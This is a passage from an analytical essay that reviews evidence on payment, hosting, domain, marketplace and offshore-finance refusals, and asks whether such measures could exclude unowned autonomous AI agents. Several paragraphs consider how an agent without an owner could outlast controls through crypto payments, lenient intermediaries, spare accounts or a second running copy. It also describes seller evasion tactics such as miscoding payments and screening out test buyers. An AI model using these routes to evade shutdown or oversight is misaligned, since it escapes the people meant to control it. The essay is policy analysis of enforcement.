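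Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell everyone else's. Only a brand's owner could file a complaint about it, so the company no longer had grounds to complain.

The pharmacies faced scattered complaints from several brand owners, and their trade was larger and more profitable. Many stayed in business by having their payments miscoded as other kinds of purchases. In 2010 almost 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct business code, but in the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. A blacklist that relied on the codes would have missed these payments. Miscoding also put the sellers at greater risk, because anybody can report a miscoded account and many banks close one as soon as they hear of it.

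### Why it matters how quickly the complaints come

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the method works when complainants cover every programme and keep following up, and that closing accounts here and there merely raises the sellers' costs. A simple calculation, with illustrative inputs, shows how much difference persistence makes. Suppose a seller's account lasts $L$ months, the bank keeps a share $h$ of its revenue when the account closes, and the seller then spends $d$ months finding a replacement. Compared with uninterrupted trading, the seller receives the fraction

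$$s = \frac{(1-h)L}{L+d}.$$

If $h$ is 10% and $d$ is half a month, the seller still receives 83% of its normal revenue when each account lasts six months. This falls to 72% when each lasts two months and 60% when each lasts one month. The one-month case is realistic, because nearly all the accounts in the study that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

Whether a seller can absorb such a loss depends on its margin. An agent whose running costs equal 75% of its normal revenue would stay in business if its accounts lasted six months, but not if they lasted two. A counterfeiter with a 60% margin would stay in business in either case.

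Sellers can protect themselves by keeping spare accounts, which brings $d$ close to zero. One pharmacy programme, 33Drugs, used accounts at four banks within six months. But spare accounts take time and money to set up, and they don't help much if a complainant makes enough purchases to find them all.

### How sellers screened out test buyers

A complaint has to start with a successful order, so sellers tried to spot people who were ordering only to identify the seller's bank. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence, a copy of the card or a prescription. Some refused cards from particular issuers, so McCoy and colleagues had to find several companies to issue their cards.

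The programmes lost many sales by protecting themselves this way. When one began requiring photo identification from new customers, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were completed. Some programmes accepted orders only from previous customers, which kept them safe but gave up a lot of business, since repeat orders had made up only about 30% of sales in an earlier study of online pharmacies.

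Card processing for risky merchants also became better organised. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators", firms that specialise in card processing for sellers of counterfeits. They screen buyers for the merchants and share blacklists of suspected test buyers with one another. Sellers no longer had to find a tolerant bank and identify investigators by themselves. This makes it easier for each seller to switch, but it also gives the card networks a small number of intermediaries to pursue.

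### PayPal and the attack-for-hire sites

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or a gamer's home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Most of their customers paid through PayPal. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, monitored 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014, then began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze the money.

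PayPal wanted to get rid of booters, but they came back under new accounts. An account lasted slightly over a week on average before the reports and about three and a half days afterwards. The share of booters able to take PayPal fell from between 70% and 80% to about half within a day or two, and later ranged between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 shut down, and most of the rest turned to other payment methods such as Bitcoin. Constant monitoring reduced the booters' access, but a determined customer can return to a strict firm, without finding a more lenient one, if opening a new account there is easy.

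Bitcoin was a poor replacement for PayPal. At one booter that accepted only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% of registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two that took PayPal. The comparison is rough, because the Bitcoin-only service had attracted a lot of press and many of its users may have signed up out of curiosity. But in 42 of the 225 support messages it received, people asked about paying by PayPal.

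*Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) analyses a leaked database from vDOS, one of the largest booters, and reports that the service earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), summarising the paper, monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month on record. PayPal income fell at first by $12,458 a month, or 44%, while Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, offsetting about half the loss. vDOS also tried other card processors, which brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 the following June, probably because each one closed the account when it learned what the business was.

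Revenue fell because customers gave up rather than change how they paid. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found in the same database that people who had paid by regulated methods such as PayPal were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, even though they had wanted an illegal service enough to pay for it. The number of attacks per month also fell by about 40%, although the attack records are incomplete.

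Damon McCoy worked on both spam studies and all the booter research, so these results are less independent than the number of papers suggests. But the kinds of evidence differ, since the researchers observed the spam sellers from outside, while the vDOS figures come from the site's own records.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

The studies apply most directly to an agent that sells to ordinary Western shoppers or small firms, as the translating agent does. If anything, it would find it harder to accept card payments than the spam sellers did, because they had people or companies to name on an application form and enough revenue to justify large initial costs. Karami and colleagues put the cost of a dedicated card account for illicit pharmacies and sellers of fake antivirus software at around $25,000 to $50,000, including capital, fees and potential fines. Groups with monthly sales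 in the millions could afford that, but the booters could not. Like the booters, an agent earning a few hundred dollars a week would need an intermediary willing to take it on.

An agent whose customers pay in cryptocurrency does not face these limits on card payments. Card payments were an effective point of control against spam largely because the sellers' customers wanted to pay by card, but an agent can choose its customers. Karami and colleagues note that payments between criminals are harder to disrupt than payments from consumers, and the same may be true of payments between agents. A program that buys data or computing power from another program can use any payment method its instructions allow. If a large share of agents' income comes from other agents, the evidence on spam is a poor guide to how well card controls would work against them.

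An autonomous agent selling online would also be harder to detect than a spam shop. A shop that offers cheap Rolexes on its front page is plainly suspect, so investigators need a test purchase only to identify its bank. An order for a translated manual would not reveal that the seller has no owner. The purchase would identify the merchant account, but the acquiring bank would still have to find out who, if anyone, was behind it.

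Someone also has to be willing to make the test purchases. Brand owners paid for them because counterfeits threatened their sales. An unowned agent that sells honest translations harms no brand owner, so complaints would fall mainly on agents that infringe or defraud. That is a reasonable result for anyone who thinks, as the Hyperdimensional essay argues, that lawful unowned agents should be left alone. A government that wanted to exclude all unowned agents would have to fund the purchases itself and persuade the card networks to treat the lack of an owner as a violation.

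The measurements are also about ten years old or more, and the number of banks that accept risky merchants today may be quite different.

Even where payment pressure worked, it rarely put the merchant out of business. vDOS had such low costs that it was still profitable on half its former revenue. It closed in September 2016, when police arrested two men in Israel who were accused of running it. If an agent had no owner, the police would have nobody to arrest, so payment firms would have to keep its income below its running costs to shut it down.

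## Hosting, domain names and marketplaces: how quickly refused customers move

Hosts, registrars and marketplaces are much easier to replace than the few banks that accept risky merchants, and researchers have measured what happened when some of them refused customers. Each case can be described by how far activity dropped, how long it took to return to its old level or settle at a new one (the recovery time), and how much stayed lost. If the recovery time is only a few days, even a complete shutdown does the customer little harm.

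| Refusal | Drop | Recovery time | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks disconnect McColo, a host, 2008 | Half to three quarters of the world's spam | Three to five months | None of the volume |
| China tightens the rules for .cn names, 2009 | Nearly all new .cn names for spam | About a month | None of the volume |
| The registrar eNom suspends pharmacy names, 2010 | 67% of a sample of such names | Not measured | Most of the suspended names |
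| 24 darknet marketplaces close, 2013–2019 | Varied | Nine days on average | About 15% of regular users, five days later |
| Many firms drop the forum Kiwi Farms, 2022 | All activity, for two separate weeks | Eight weeks | About half the activity |

These are counts of different things (emails, domain names, traders and forum posts), so the rows allow only a rough comparison.

### McColo and its two network suppliers

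McColo was a California hosting company whose customers included distributors of child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and the operators of several botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Complaints to McColo achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008, after seeing the findings of a Washington Post investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet withdrew their service. Six major botnets lost contact with their control servers.

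Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply once McColo was offline. The provider had rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, and it rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards. Kelly (2008) reported a dramatic decrease in spam at his Irish hosting firm in *McColo and SPAM*, a message to a mailing list for network operators. But another operator on the list, who received over two million messages a day, had seen no decrease.

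Clayton's data stop on 24 November, so the dates of the recovery come from other accounts. Kelly saw spam gradually returning in early December, though not yet at full strength. Hines (2009), in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, put the original fall at 50% to 75% and wrote in early February that it had not lasted. De Maesschalck (2009), in *Spam levels back to 94 percent of all e-mail*, relayed a New York Times report that spam had grown by about 1.2% a day that year and by April made up roughly the same share of email as before the shutdown. At that rate, a volume that had fallen by 70% would need about 100 days to recover, which fits the other dates.

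Renting a new server takes far less than three months. The delay probably came from the hijacked computers, whose malicious software was written to contact McColo's addresses. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, expected the gangs to have to infect many more machines with software that got its instructions from elsewhere. So the recovery time depended mostly on how closely the customers' systems were tied to their host. An agent whose clients reach it through its own domain name is much less tied to any one host, and could expect to be back online far sooner.

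Spam returned to its earlier volume but came from fewer spammers, according to *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009). De Maesschalck also passed on evidence that spammers were building decentralised botnets, which nobody could switch off by disconnecting a single host.

### Why a host's own suppliers can matter more than the host

Even a host that owns its machines has to buy connections to the rest of the internet from other networks, usually a handful of companies at most. McColo had two such suppliers. When both cut it off, every botnet controller on its servers went offline at once. Nobody had to identify the bad customers one by one or persuade McColo to be less lenient.

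The network companies also had less to lose than McColo. McColo earned part of its revenue from customers other hosts would have refused, so expelling them would have cost it much of its business, while Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric each risked losing one client.

Disconnecting a host also takes its lawful customers offline, and Spamhaus assumed that McColo's shutdown had set back any police investigations of the criminals there. Networks are reluctant to disconnect a large, respectable company over a few bad servers. Spamhaus had warned about McColo for several years before anyone acted, and thought that only a concerted effort that included the press had got it disconnected.

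### MaxiDed and the price of leniency

Hosts that wanted to keep such customers responded by operating without their own networks. MaxiDed, registered in Dominica, advertised which kinds of abuse each of its servers permitted. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018, and the Dutch police gave researchers its database, which covered more than seven years. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) found in *Platforms in Everything* that MaxiDed was mainly a marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies, and MaxiDed found customers, handled payments and kept 20%. When a customer placed an order, the merchant rented the server from the company that owned it.

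The merchants drew on 394 hosting companies, fifteen of which supplied half of the servers sold with permission for abuse. Noroozian and colleagues think that warning those fifteen firms would not have closed the trade, because the merchants had hundreds of alternatives and the two biggest merchants had only five of the fifteen in common.

Most of the 394 were legitimate businesses that did not want to host criminals. They still count as lenient in the coverage calculation because the servers stayed up. In any category of permitted abuse, hosts ended at most 23% of leases early, compared with 16% for servers sold without such permission. A stricter identity check by the host would have identified the merchant but not the final customer. An unowned agent could benefit from the same arrangement, since the merchant can pass checks that the agent can't.

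Lenient hosting was also cheap. The median virtual server cost $35 a month if the host permitted abuse, compared with $25 otherwise. For the riskiest uses, such as sending traffic under a false address, the median price was about three and a half times that of an ordinary server. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if they lost a server, so they rented for short periods. The riskiest group typically paid for 31 days at a time, and when a host cut one of these customers off early, the median loss was six days of prepaid use.

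MaxiDed never ran short of servers on which abuse was allowed. Its merchants listed 14,931 such packages, and customers bought only about a fifth of them. Demand and thin margins limited the business. Revenue over the whole period was $3.4 million, and about $280,000 remained after payments to merchants and hosts but before wages, offices and equipment. A 9% rise in those payments would have wiped out the profit. This understates how profitable the business was, because its owners also ran a file-sharing service that used about $400,000 worth of servers without paying. If that service had paid, the payments to merchants and hosts could have risen by about 22% before the profit disappeared. Even so, MaxiDed made a loss in 2017.

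Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest raising such platforms' costs, partly through a credible threat of prosecution. That might close one platform or push up its prices, but it would not remove the 394 companies that supplied the servers. The database ends with the seizure, so it has no record of where MaxiDed's customers went. Its merchants could have moved to another platform.

Governments acted against several hosts of this type in 2025. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on the Russian host Zservers in February and on another, Media Land, in November. The US Treasury sanctioned a third, Aeza Group, in July. Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers in November from a host that advertised its refusal to cooperate with the authorities. Aeza provides the best evidence of any effect. In November the Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a British-registered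 company that it described as a front Aeza had used to move its network addresses after the July sanctions. The July sanctions had evidently forced Aeza to reorganise, but it was still operating four months later. It is less clear what happened to these hosts' customers.

A move like Aeza's is hard for outsiders to follow. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an analysis by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes operators who rent through resellers at mainstream providers and often change addresses, which makes blocking them "a game of whack-a-mole". Censys sells tools for this kind of tracking, but its description matches the MaxiDed records.

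### Domain names: a new ending or a new registrar

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured two attempts to deny domain names to spammers, made a year apart and with quite different designs.

The first applied to everyone who wanted a name ending in .cn. For much of 2007 and 2008 the Chinese registry had sold these names for one yuan, then worth under 15 US cents, and asked for little documentation. Spammers bought them in bulk, used each one briefly and switched to others as the names were blacklisted. On 14 December 2009 the registry began to require paper documents and restricted registration by individuals, and the lowest price rose to about 69 yuan, or $10.

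New .cn registrations by spammers almost stopped within days. Some of the fall came before the announcement, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a few buyers had inside knowledge. By mid-January the spammers were registering Russian .ru names as fast as they had once registered .cn names. Meanwhile they kept using their old .cn names, which lasted about six weeks, so they never ran out of names. The total volume of spam did not change.

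Every registrar that sold .cn names had to follow the new rules, so they covered nearly all of that ending. But there were roughly 250 country endings and 20 general ones, and spammers had no reason to prefer one over another, so one registry's strictness added very little coverage overall. Still, spammers had not returned to .cn in any number by mid-March 2010, when the data end.

The second attempt relied on complaints to eNom, a registrar with about 8% of the world market and a reputation for ignoring reports of illegal pharmacies. In September 2010 eNom agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that verifies online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com names that led to online pharmacies and were advertised in spam that autumn. Of the 1,223 registered through eNom, 825 ended up on hold, 151 others were transferred by their owners to new registrars, and another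 190 were still working when the study ended. One pharmacy programme accounted for 100 of the transfers, all to the same new registrar within three days, probably to escape further suspensions.

The suspensions probably did less damage than a 67% loss implies. Among the names registered elsewhere, 47% also disappeared before they expired, so some of eNom's would have been lost anyway. eNom also acted late, suspending most of the 825 on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the spam that advertised them. Liu and colleagues cite a study of one botnet whose names stayed in use for less than six days on average, so many of eNom's had presumably served their purpose long before they went offline. Since only 9% of the pharmacy names were registered through eNom, the sellers could register new ones almost anywhere.

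Liu and colleagues suggest that the owners who transferred their names were protecting an investment, such as the work of getting a name to rank well in search results. If so, an honest business would be more vulnerable than a spammer. A spammer loses a few dollars with each name, whereas the translating agent would lose the address its customers have saved and, if it had to start again under another name, might spend months rebuilding its trade.

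### Marketplaces that close and the traders who leave them

Darknet marketplaces are websites, reachable only through anonymising software, where people trade drugs, stolen card details and false documents. They disappear often and without warning, so researchers have many chances to see where the traders go.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 closures among 31 marketplaces. Police raids caused nine, administrators ran off with users' money in twelve, and three were voluntary. Because the marketplaces took Bitcoin, whose transactions are public, the researchers could follow payments from one marketplace to the next. Chainalysis, an analysis firm where some of the researchers worked, had already sorted the payment addresses by probable owner, a method that can produce errors.

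After each closure, total trade across all the marketplaces dropped, then recovered within nine days on average. The median was three days, as a few slow recoveries raised the average. Five days after a closure, 85% of the regular users the researchers would have expected to see had traded on another marketplace. The users who moved had a median trading volume of about $3,900, ten times that of those who did not, which helps explain why trade recovered even though some people left.

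Two thirds of the users who moved in the first week went to the same marketplace, usually one of the largest remaining or one that already shared many users with the closed site. Nobody had to organise the move, because buyers want to be where most sellers are and sellers want to be where most buyers are.

This is why the nine-day figure is a poor guide for an agent that a marketplace bans. When a marketplace closes, buyers and sellers look for another one at the same time, but when it removes one seller, that seller's customers can stay and buy from someone else. The study also counts buyers and sellers together, so it can't show how long a typical seller took to recover. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023), which covers 31 markets from 2011 to 2021, separates the two groups and attributes the system's resilience mostly to buyers who trade on several markets at once.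 A banned agent would likewise do best if its customers already used other marketplaces. Otherwise, it would have to find new customers.

### Kiwi Farms: many firms refuse at once

The broadest of these refusals targeted one customer, Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender or disabled people. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had already dropped it in 2016, hundreds of hosts had banned it between 2014 and 2019, and its registrar had given it 14 days to leave in 2021. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, found that none of this reduced the forum's overall activity, because it always had time to find a replacement.

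In August 2022 a forum member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. She began a Twitter campaign to make technology firms drop the forum, starting with Cloudflare, which shielded it from denial-of-service attacks. Cloudflare at first defended serving the forum, then dropped it on 3 September, citing an immediate threat to human life. Cloudflare's Russian replacement, DDoS-Guard, dropped the forum two days later. A third protection firm, DiamWall, and one of the forum's domain suppliers dropped it on 15 September. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September.

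After the forum returned, several carriers deeper in the network blocked traffic to it. They included four of the roughly 15 largest in the world, known as Tier 1 networks, which reach the whole internet without paying another company to connect them. The forum disappeared for another week when one of these, Zayo, blocked it on 23 October. It was back by 30 October, after its operator found a route through other carriers. Apart from one later block and some attacks, it stayed up for the rest of the year, on servers belonging to a company its owner had founded.

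So the most extensive coverage in any of these cases closed the forum for two weeks out of eight, but posts, active users and traffic were still about half their earlier level at the end of 2022. Around 87% of casual users had gone, but about half of the core members, the 9% who had written most of the posts, stayed and kept posting nearly as often. Most of the activity that moved went to the forum's own Telegram channels and came back when the site did. The dispute also drew attention to the forum, since visits doubled the day after Cloudflare withdrew. Vu and colleagues detected no significant shift to the forum's main rival, and they could not measure whether harassment fell. The campaign partly succeeded in hurting the forum but failed to close it permanently.

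The forum survived because its owner kept working on it while it was down. He had copies of everything, wrote his own defences against attack and told members where to find the site next. An unowned agent might have nobody to do this for it. If a host deleted the server holding its only running copy, the agent could not look for another host and would stay offline permanently. An agent with a second copy elsewhere, or a human sympathiser, would be in the same position as the forum.

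### When refusal lasted and when it faded

The campaign against Kiwi Farms depended on attention. Its supporters sent nearly 900 tweets on 25 August, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later, and almost none two weeks after that. Once the site went down, the activist announced that it was dead and she was moving on. The forum's members had a stronger reason to persist than the people trying to remove them. Vu and colleagues doubt that a government would do better with court orders, since each round would take months, whereas the firms had acted within hours. They expect such orders to have little effect unless the authorities can also arrest or otherwise stop the people who maintain the site.

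The Chinese registry's rule applied automatically to every new registration and needed no campaign, so it kept spammers out of .cn for as long as anyone measured. But it bound only one registry. The firms that dropped Kiwi Farms covered several layers, but only for a few weeks. No refusal in these cases was both broad and permanent, and an agent that could wait would probably have outlasted the broad ones. An agent doing harmless work would be unlikely to provoke a campaign.

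A refusal may be more likely to last where a service has few suppliers, but those suppliers can also be the most reluctant to refuse. Harica, a Greek organisation, is one of only two that issue security certificates for sites on the dark web. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates and gave the forum three days to find another issuer. It received threats and abuse, along with one polite message pointing out how few alternatives the forum had. The next day Harica postponed its decision to wait for the police to investigate. A host that is one of thousands can refuse a customer without much worry because the customer will find another, but Harica had to consider that its refusal might leave the forum without a certificate.

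## Offshore jurisdictions: what happens when nearly every country complies

The refusals in hosting, domain names and marketplaces were either narrow or short-lived. Governments have acted more broadly and for longer against secret offshore bank accounts, so offshore finance is the closest real test of near-universal coverage.

A tax haven here means a country or territory whose banks accept foreigners' money and keep the details from the tax authorities in the owners' home countries. Holding money abroad is legal, but owners generally have to declare the income it earns. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory research centre, more than 90% of offshore financial wealth went undeclared before the recent reforms.

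Tax evaders want secrecy from a haven. A bank that reports its foreign customers may still hold their money, but it does not keep the accounts secret. Coverage here is therefore the share of financial centres that require their banks to report. Each government decides for all the banks in its territory, so there are far fewer separate decisions than in hosting.

### The 2009 treaties and where the deposits went

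In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 governments threatened economic sanctions against havens that would not exchange bank information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 42 such havens and required each to sign at least 12 information-exchange treaties. Within five days all of them had promised to do so, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over. By the end of the year havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

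The treaties required little, because a tax authority could ask only about a specific taxpayer, and only if it already had a well-documented suspicion. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 such requests under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which counted towards the required 12 but did not help the countries losing tax.

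Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, measured what the treaties did to bank deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, gave them confidential figures for 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. For every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, the figures gave the amount that residents of each foreign country held in each haven. The researchers could therefore compare French deposits in Switzerland before and after the French-Swiss treaty, and set the change against that in pairs of countries without a treaty. They estimated

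$$\log D_{ijq} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Signed}_{ijq} + \gamma_{ij} + \theta_q + \varepsilon_{ijq},$$

where $D_{ijq}$ is the deposits that residents of country $i$ hold in haven $j$ in quarter $q$, and $\text{Signed}$ equals one if the two have a treaty. The term $\gamma_{ij}$ absorbs anything permanent about the pair, such as distance or a shared language. The term $\theta_q$ absorbs anything that affected all pairs in that quarter, such as the financial crisis. The estimate of $\beta$ was about $-0.116$, which means that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%.

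Some of the deposits belonged to multinational companies, which had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, a treaty led them to withdraw about 22% of their money. Most evaders evidently thought the risk was too small to justify moving it.

The money that did move mostly went to other havens. Total deposits in the 18 havens that report to the Bank for International Settlements stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens it had no treaty with, but not in havens it did have one with. The increase was 1.8% in havens that had also stayed outside a European Union scheme for taxing savers' interest.

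For example, after the French-Swiss treaty, somebody secretly recorded the wealth manager of one of France's richest people discussing $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, because none of them had agreed to exchange information with France. Newspapers reported the recordings, and the money went back to France.

The 11% estimate is fairly secure. When Johannesen and Zucman repeated the calculation for deposits between banks, which tax treaties should not affect, they found no change. The estimate of where the money went is shakier, because the effect disappears once the calculation controls for year-by-year changes in each country and each haven. The data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three quarters of foreigners' holdings in Switzerland. Accounts held through a company are recorded under that company's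 country, so a French saver's Swiss account appears as Panamanian if a Panamanian company is the nominal owner. Such accounts may have shrunk much more after the treaties than accounts in people's own names.

### Reporting without waiting for a request

In 2014 governments agreed on a stronger system, the Common Reporting Standard, which they began to put into effect in 2016. Banks and other financial firms have to work out which of their customers live abroad. Every year they tell their own tax authority about those customers' balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling assets, even if nobody suspects the customers of anything. That authority passes the information to the authorities where the customers live.

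According to Parrinello, 118 tax administrations took part in 2022, when the system covered about €12.6 trillion of offshore wealth, and 125 took part in 2025. Although that is little more than half of the world's 220 or so countries and territories, the participants include the main offshore centres, and many of the others lack banks that a wealthy foreigner would trust with money. Formal coverage is therefore much higher among places that could plausibly offer secret accounts than among all countries.

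The United States, the world's largest financial centre, has stayed out. It has its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, under which foreign financial firms report their American customers to the US tax authority, and it exchanges information through agreements with individual countries.

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, studied the system's early effect with the same kind of deposit data for late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. They compared deposits in havens with deposits elsewhere, which the new rules should not have reduced, and found that the standard reduced haven deposits by 11.5%. They also concluded that the United States had become an attractive place for foreigners to move deposits, despite some 4,000 links between pairs of countries that now exchanged information. Their 2018 draft had called the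 country only "potentially attractive". The finding covers only bank deposits in the first year or two, so it is better evidence that some money moved to the United States than of how much has settled there since.

In *A Call to Action*, Spengel, Casi and colleagues (2019) compared the national laws of 41 countries and concluded that automatic exchange can end cross-border tax evasion only if every attractive location for illicit money disappears. They called for international pressure on the United States to join. Their conclusion is the weakest-link objection applied to countries. It is correct about ending evasion altogether, but a system that falls well short of that could still recover a great deal of tax.

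### How much wealth is still hidden

Deposit figures don't show how much the standard achieved, because an account holder who starts paying tax has no need to move the money. Researchers at the EU Tax Observatory therefore worked with the Danish tax authority, which could see how much previously hidden wealth the new reports had revealed. They estimated that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax that residents owed on offshore wealth and did not pay. The offshore wealth escaping the authorities fell by a factor of three, which would leave about 30% hidden if over 90% was hidden beforehand.

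Total offshore wealth did not fall. Most owners left their money where it was but lost their secrecy. This is a much better result than the 2009 treaties produced, when owners could keep their secrecy by transferring their money elsewhere.

Denmark has a capable tax authority, and Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well. In a preliminary comparison, the Observatory's researchers found that the wealth reported from havens was about 40% lower than their estimates of what is held there.

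Companies probably account for much of the gap. Boas and colleagues (2025), whose work Parrinello summarises, examined reports from 16 countries and found that companies and similar entities held only 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth. Some tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of individuals' directly held accounts to a taxpayer. For entities that merely hold investments, the figure in Denmark and Britain was 60%. Banks do not have to report who owns an "active" business, and the customer first declares whether a company is active. The bank is supposed to check, but it may not want to lose the client.

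Bomare and Collin (2025) analysed leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man and found that it did not have to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries, because the rules passed the duty to report to funds, trust companies and wealth managers acting for the clients. Clients controlled some of these firms, so those clients were in effect reporting on themselves.

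Other owners switched to assets the standard does not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, roughly $45 billion, went into British property. Some countries also sell citizenship, occasionally for as little as $100,000, and a buyer may then get a bank to send its reports to the new country instead of the one where the tax is due. Governments plan to extend reporting to cryptocurrency and property, with the first exchanges in 2028. As of January 2026, 75 countries had committed to reporting on cryptocurrency and 50 to reporting on property, compared with 125 in the original system.

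A country can also participate but enforce the rules weakly. Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023), whom Parrinello cites, found that strong enforcement by a haven increased the money its customers brought home by up to 73%, while customers of havens with weak enforcement did not respond. The count of 125 participants is therefore an upper limit on coverage.

Still, the result in Denmark was better than the weakest-link argument implies. Danes with secret accounts could have moved them to the United States or hidden them behind a company, but most apparently did neither, most likely because avoiding the rules would have cost many of them more than they stood to gain. The average account in the 16-country data held about $70,000, too little to justify spending much on lawyers and shell companies. But Danish and Spanish residents' accounts in havens were on average six times as large as their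 accounts elsewhere, so the wealthiest owners had the money and the incentive to pay for ways around the rules.

It is hard to say which of these people an unowned agent would resemble. The tedium of finding a new supplier must have discouraged some Danes, but it would not discourage an agent. However, an agent earning a few hundred dollars a week could not afford an elaborate legal structure, and neither could the owner of a small Swiss account.

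### Why the last haven is the hardest to close

Tax havens compete for business, so each one that closes leaves more for the rest. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) analyzes how this affects a campaign that deals with havens one at a time.

Their model has one high-tax country and two havens, A and B. Suppose, for illustration, that the country's residents own 100 units of capital. 50 units always stay at home, 10 will go only to haven A, and 10 only to haven B, perhaps because of language or distance. The other 30 go to whichever haven charges the lower fee. For simplicity, the country taxes the capital itself at 20%. The havens charge their fee in place of the tax, so they can't charge more than 20%.

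While both havens are open, they undercut each other to win the 30 mobile units. Either haven can instead charge its 10 loyal units the full 20% and earn 2. In equilibrium, competition keeps both from earning more than this on average. If A closes, B can charge 20% on all 40 units within its reach and earn 8. In general, with $h$ loyal units attached to each haven, $m$ mobile units and a tax rate of $r$, each haven earns $hr$ on average when both are open, and the remaining haven earns $(h+m)r$ when one closes.

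Now suppose that the government pays havens to close. Elsayyad and Konrad use payments to keep the model simple, but a threat would have to outweigh the same earnings. If the government approaches A first, A accepts 2, the amount it would have earned in competition. B then demands 8. The government pays 10 in total and recovers 10 in tax on the 50 units that come home, so it gains nothing. It also gains nothing by closing only A, since it pays 2 and recovers 2 in tax.

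Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that the country is worse off in both cases, because savers who used cheap havens now pay higher fees. They count the fees that tax evaders save as a benefit to the nation, which many governments would reject. But even a government that ignored those savings would only break even.

Suppose instead that the country makes both havens a simultaneous offer of 2 each, on condition that both accept. If either refuses, both stay open and go on competing, so neither can become the sole survivor. Each therefore compares the offer with the 2 it earns under competition, not the 8 it would earn alone, and the country pays 4 to recover 10. However, a haven that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by accepting, so both might refuse. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a very small payment to any haven that accepts alone, which is enough to break the tie.

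If the offers must be made one at a time, it is cheapest to start with the haven that has the most loyal customers. The information treaties of the time mainly involved smaller havens.

The 2009 treaties fit the argument reasonably well. Each haven needed to sign only 12, so it had reason to stop there and take the customers that others were losing. Johannesen and Zucman cite the model in support of a single agreement covering all havens. Their data confirm that the remaining havens gained business but not that they raised prices, because the data do not include fees.

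The Common Reporting Standard came closer to a simultaneous agreement, since governments settled on one set of rules, though they joined over several years. The number of participants has kept rising, which the model would predict only if pressure on the remaining countries was rising too. Johannesen and Zucman suggest that havens may also gain from joining, because a cleaner reputation could attract other financial business. The United States is a different kind of holdout. Larger countries can threaten to cut off a small haven's access to correspondent banks, or to impose secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for dealing with the haven, but neither threat is credible against the country that issues the dollar.

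The holdout argument is weaker for hosting because it depends on closures leaving very few suppliers. MaxiDed's merchants had so many hosting companies to draw on that closing a hundred of them would probably have changed the price very little. Closures would raise prices much more in a layer with few suppliers, such as card networks, where the last lenient firm could charge almost whatever its customers could pay. That firm might take most of an agent's profit, but it would want the agent to stay in business.

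### Rules on paper and the sale of anonymous companies

People usually hide offshore accounts behind shell companies, which have a legal identity but no real business. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the world's standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards, so on paper the rule covers nearly every country.

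The experiment by Sharman's group, which LoPucki relies on, tested whether the firms that set up companies follow those rules. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman searched the web and found 1,785 of these firms in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. They emailed the firms in the names of 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs private. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers waited at least three months before contacting the same firm again, to avoid suspicion.

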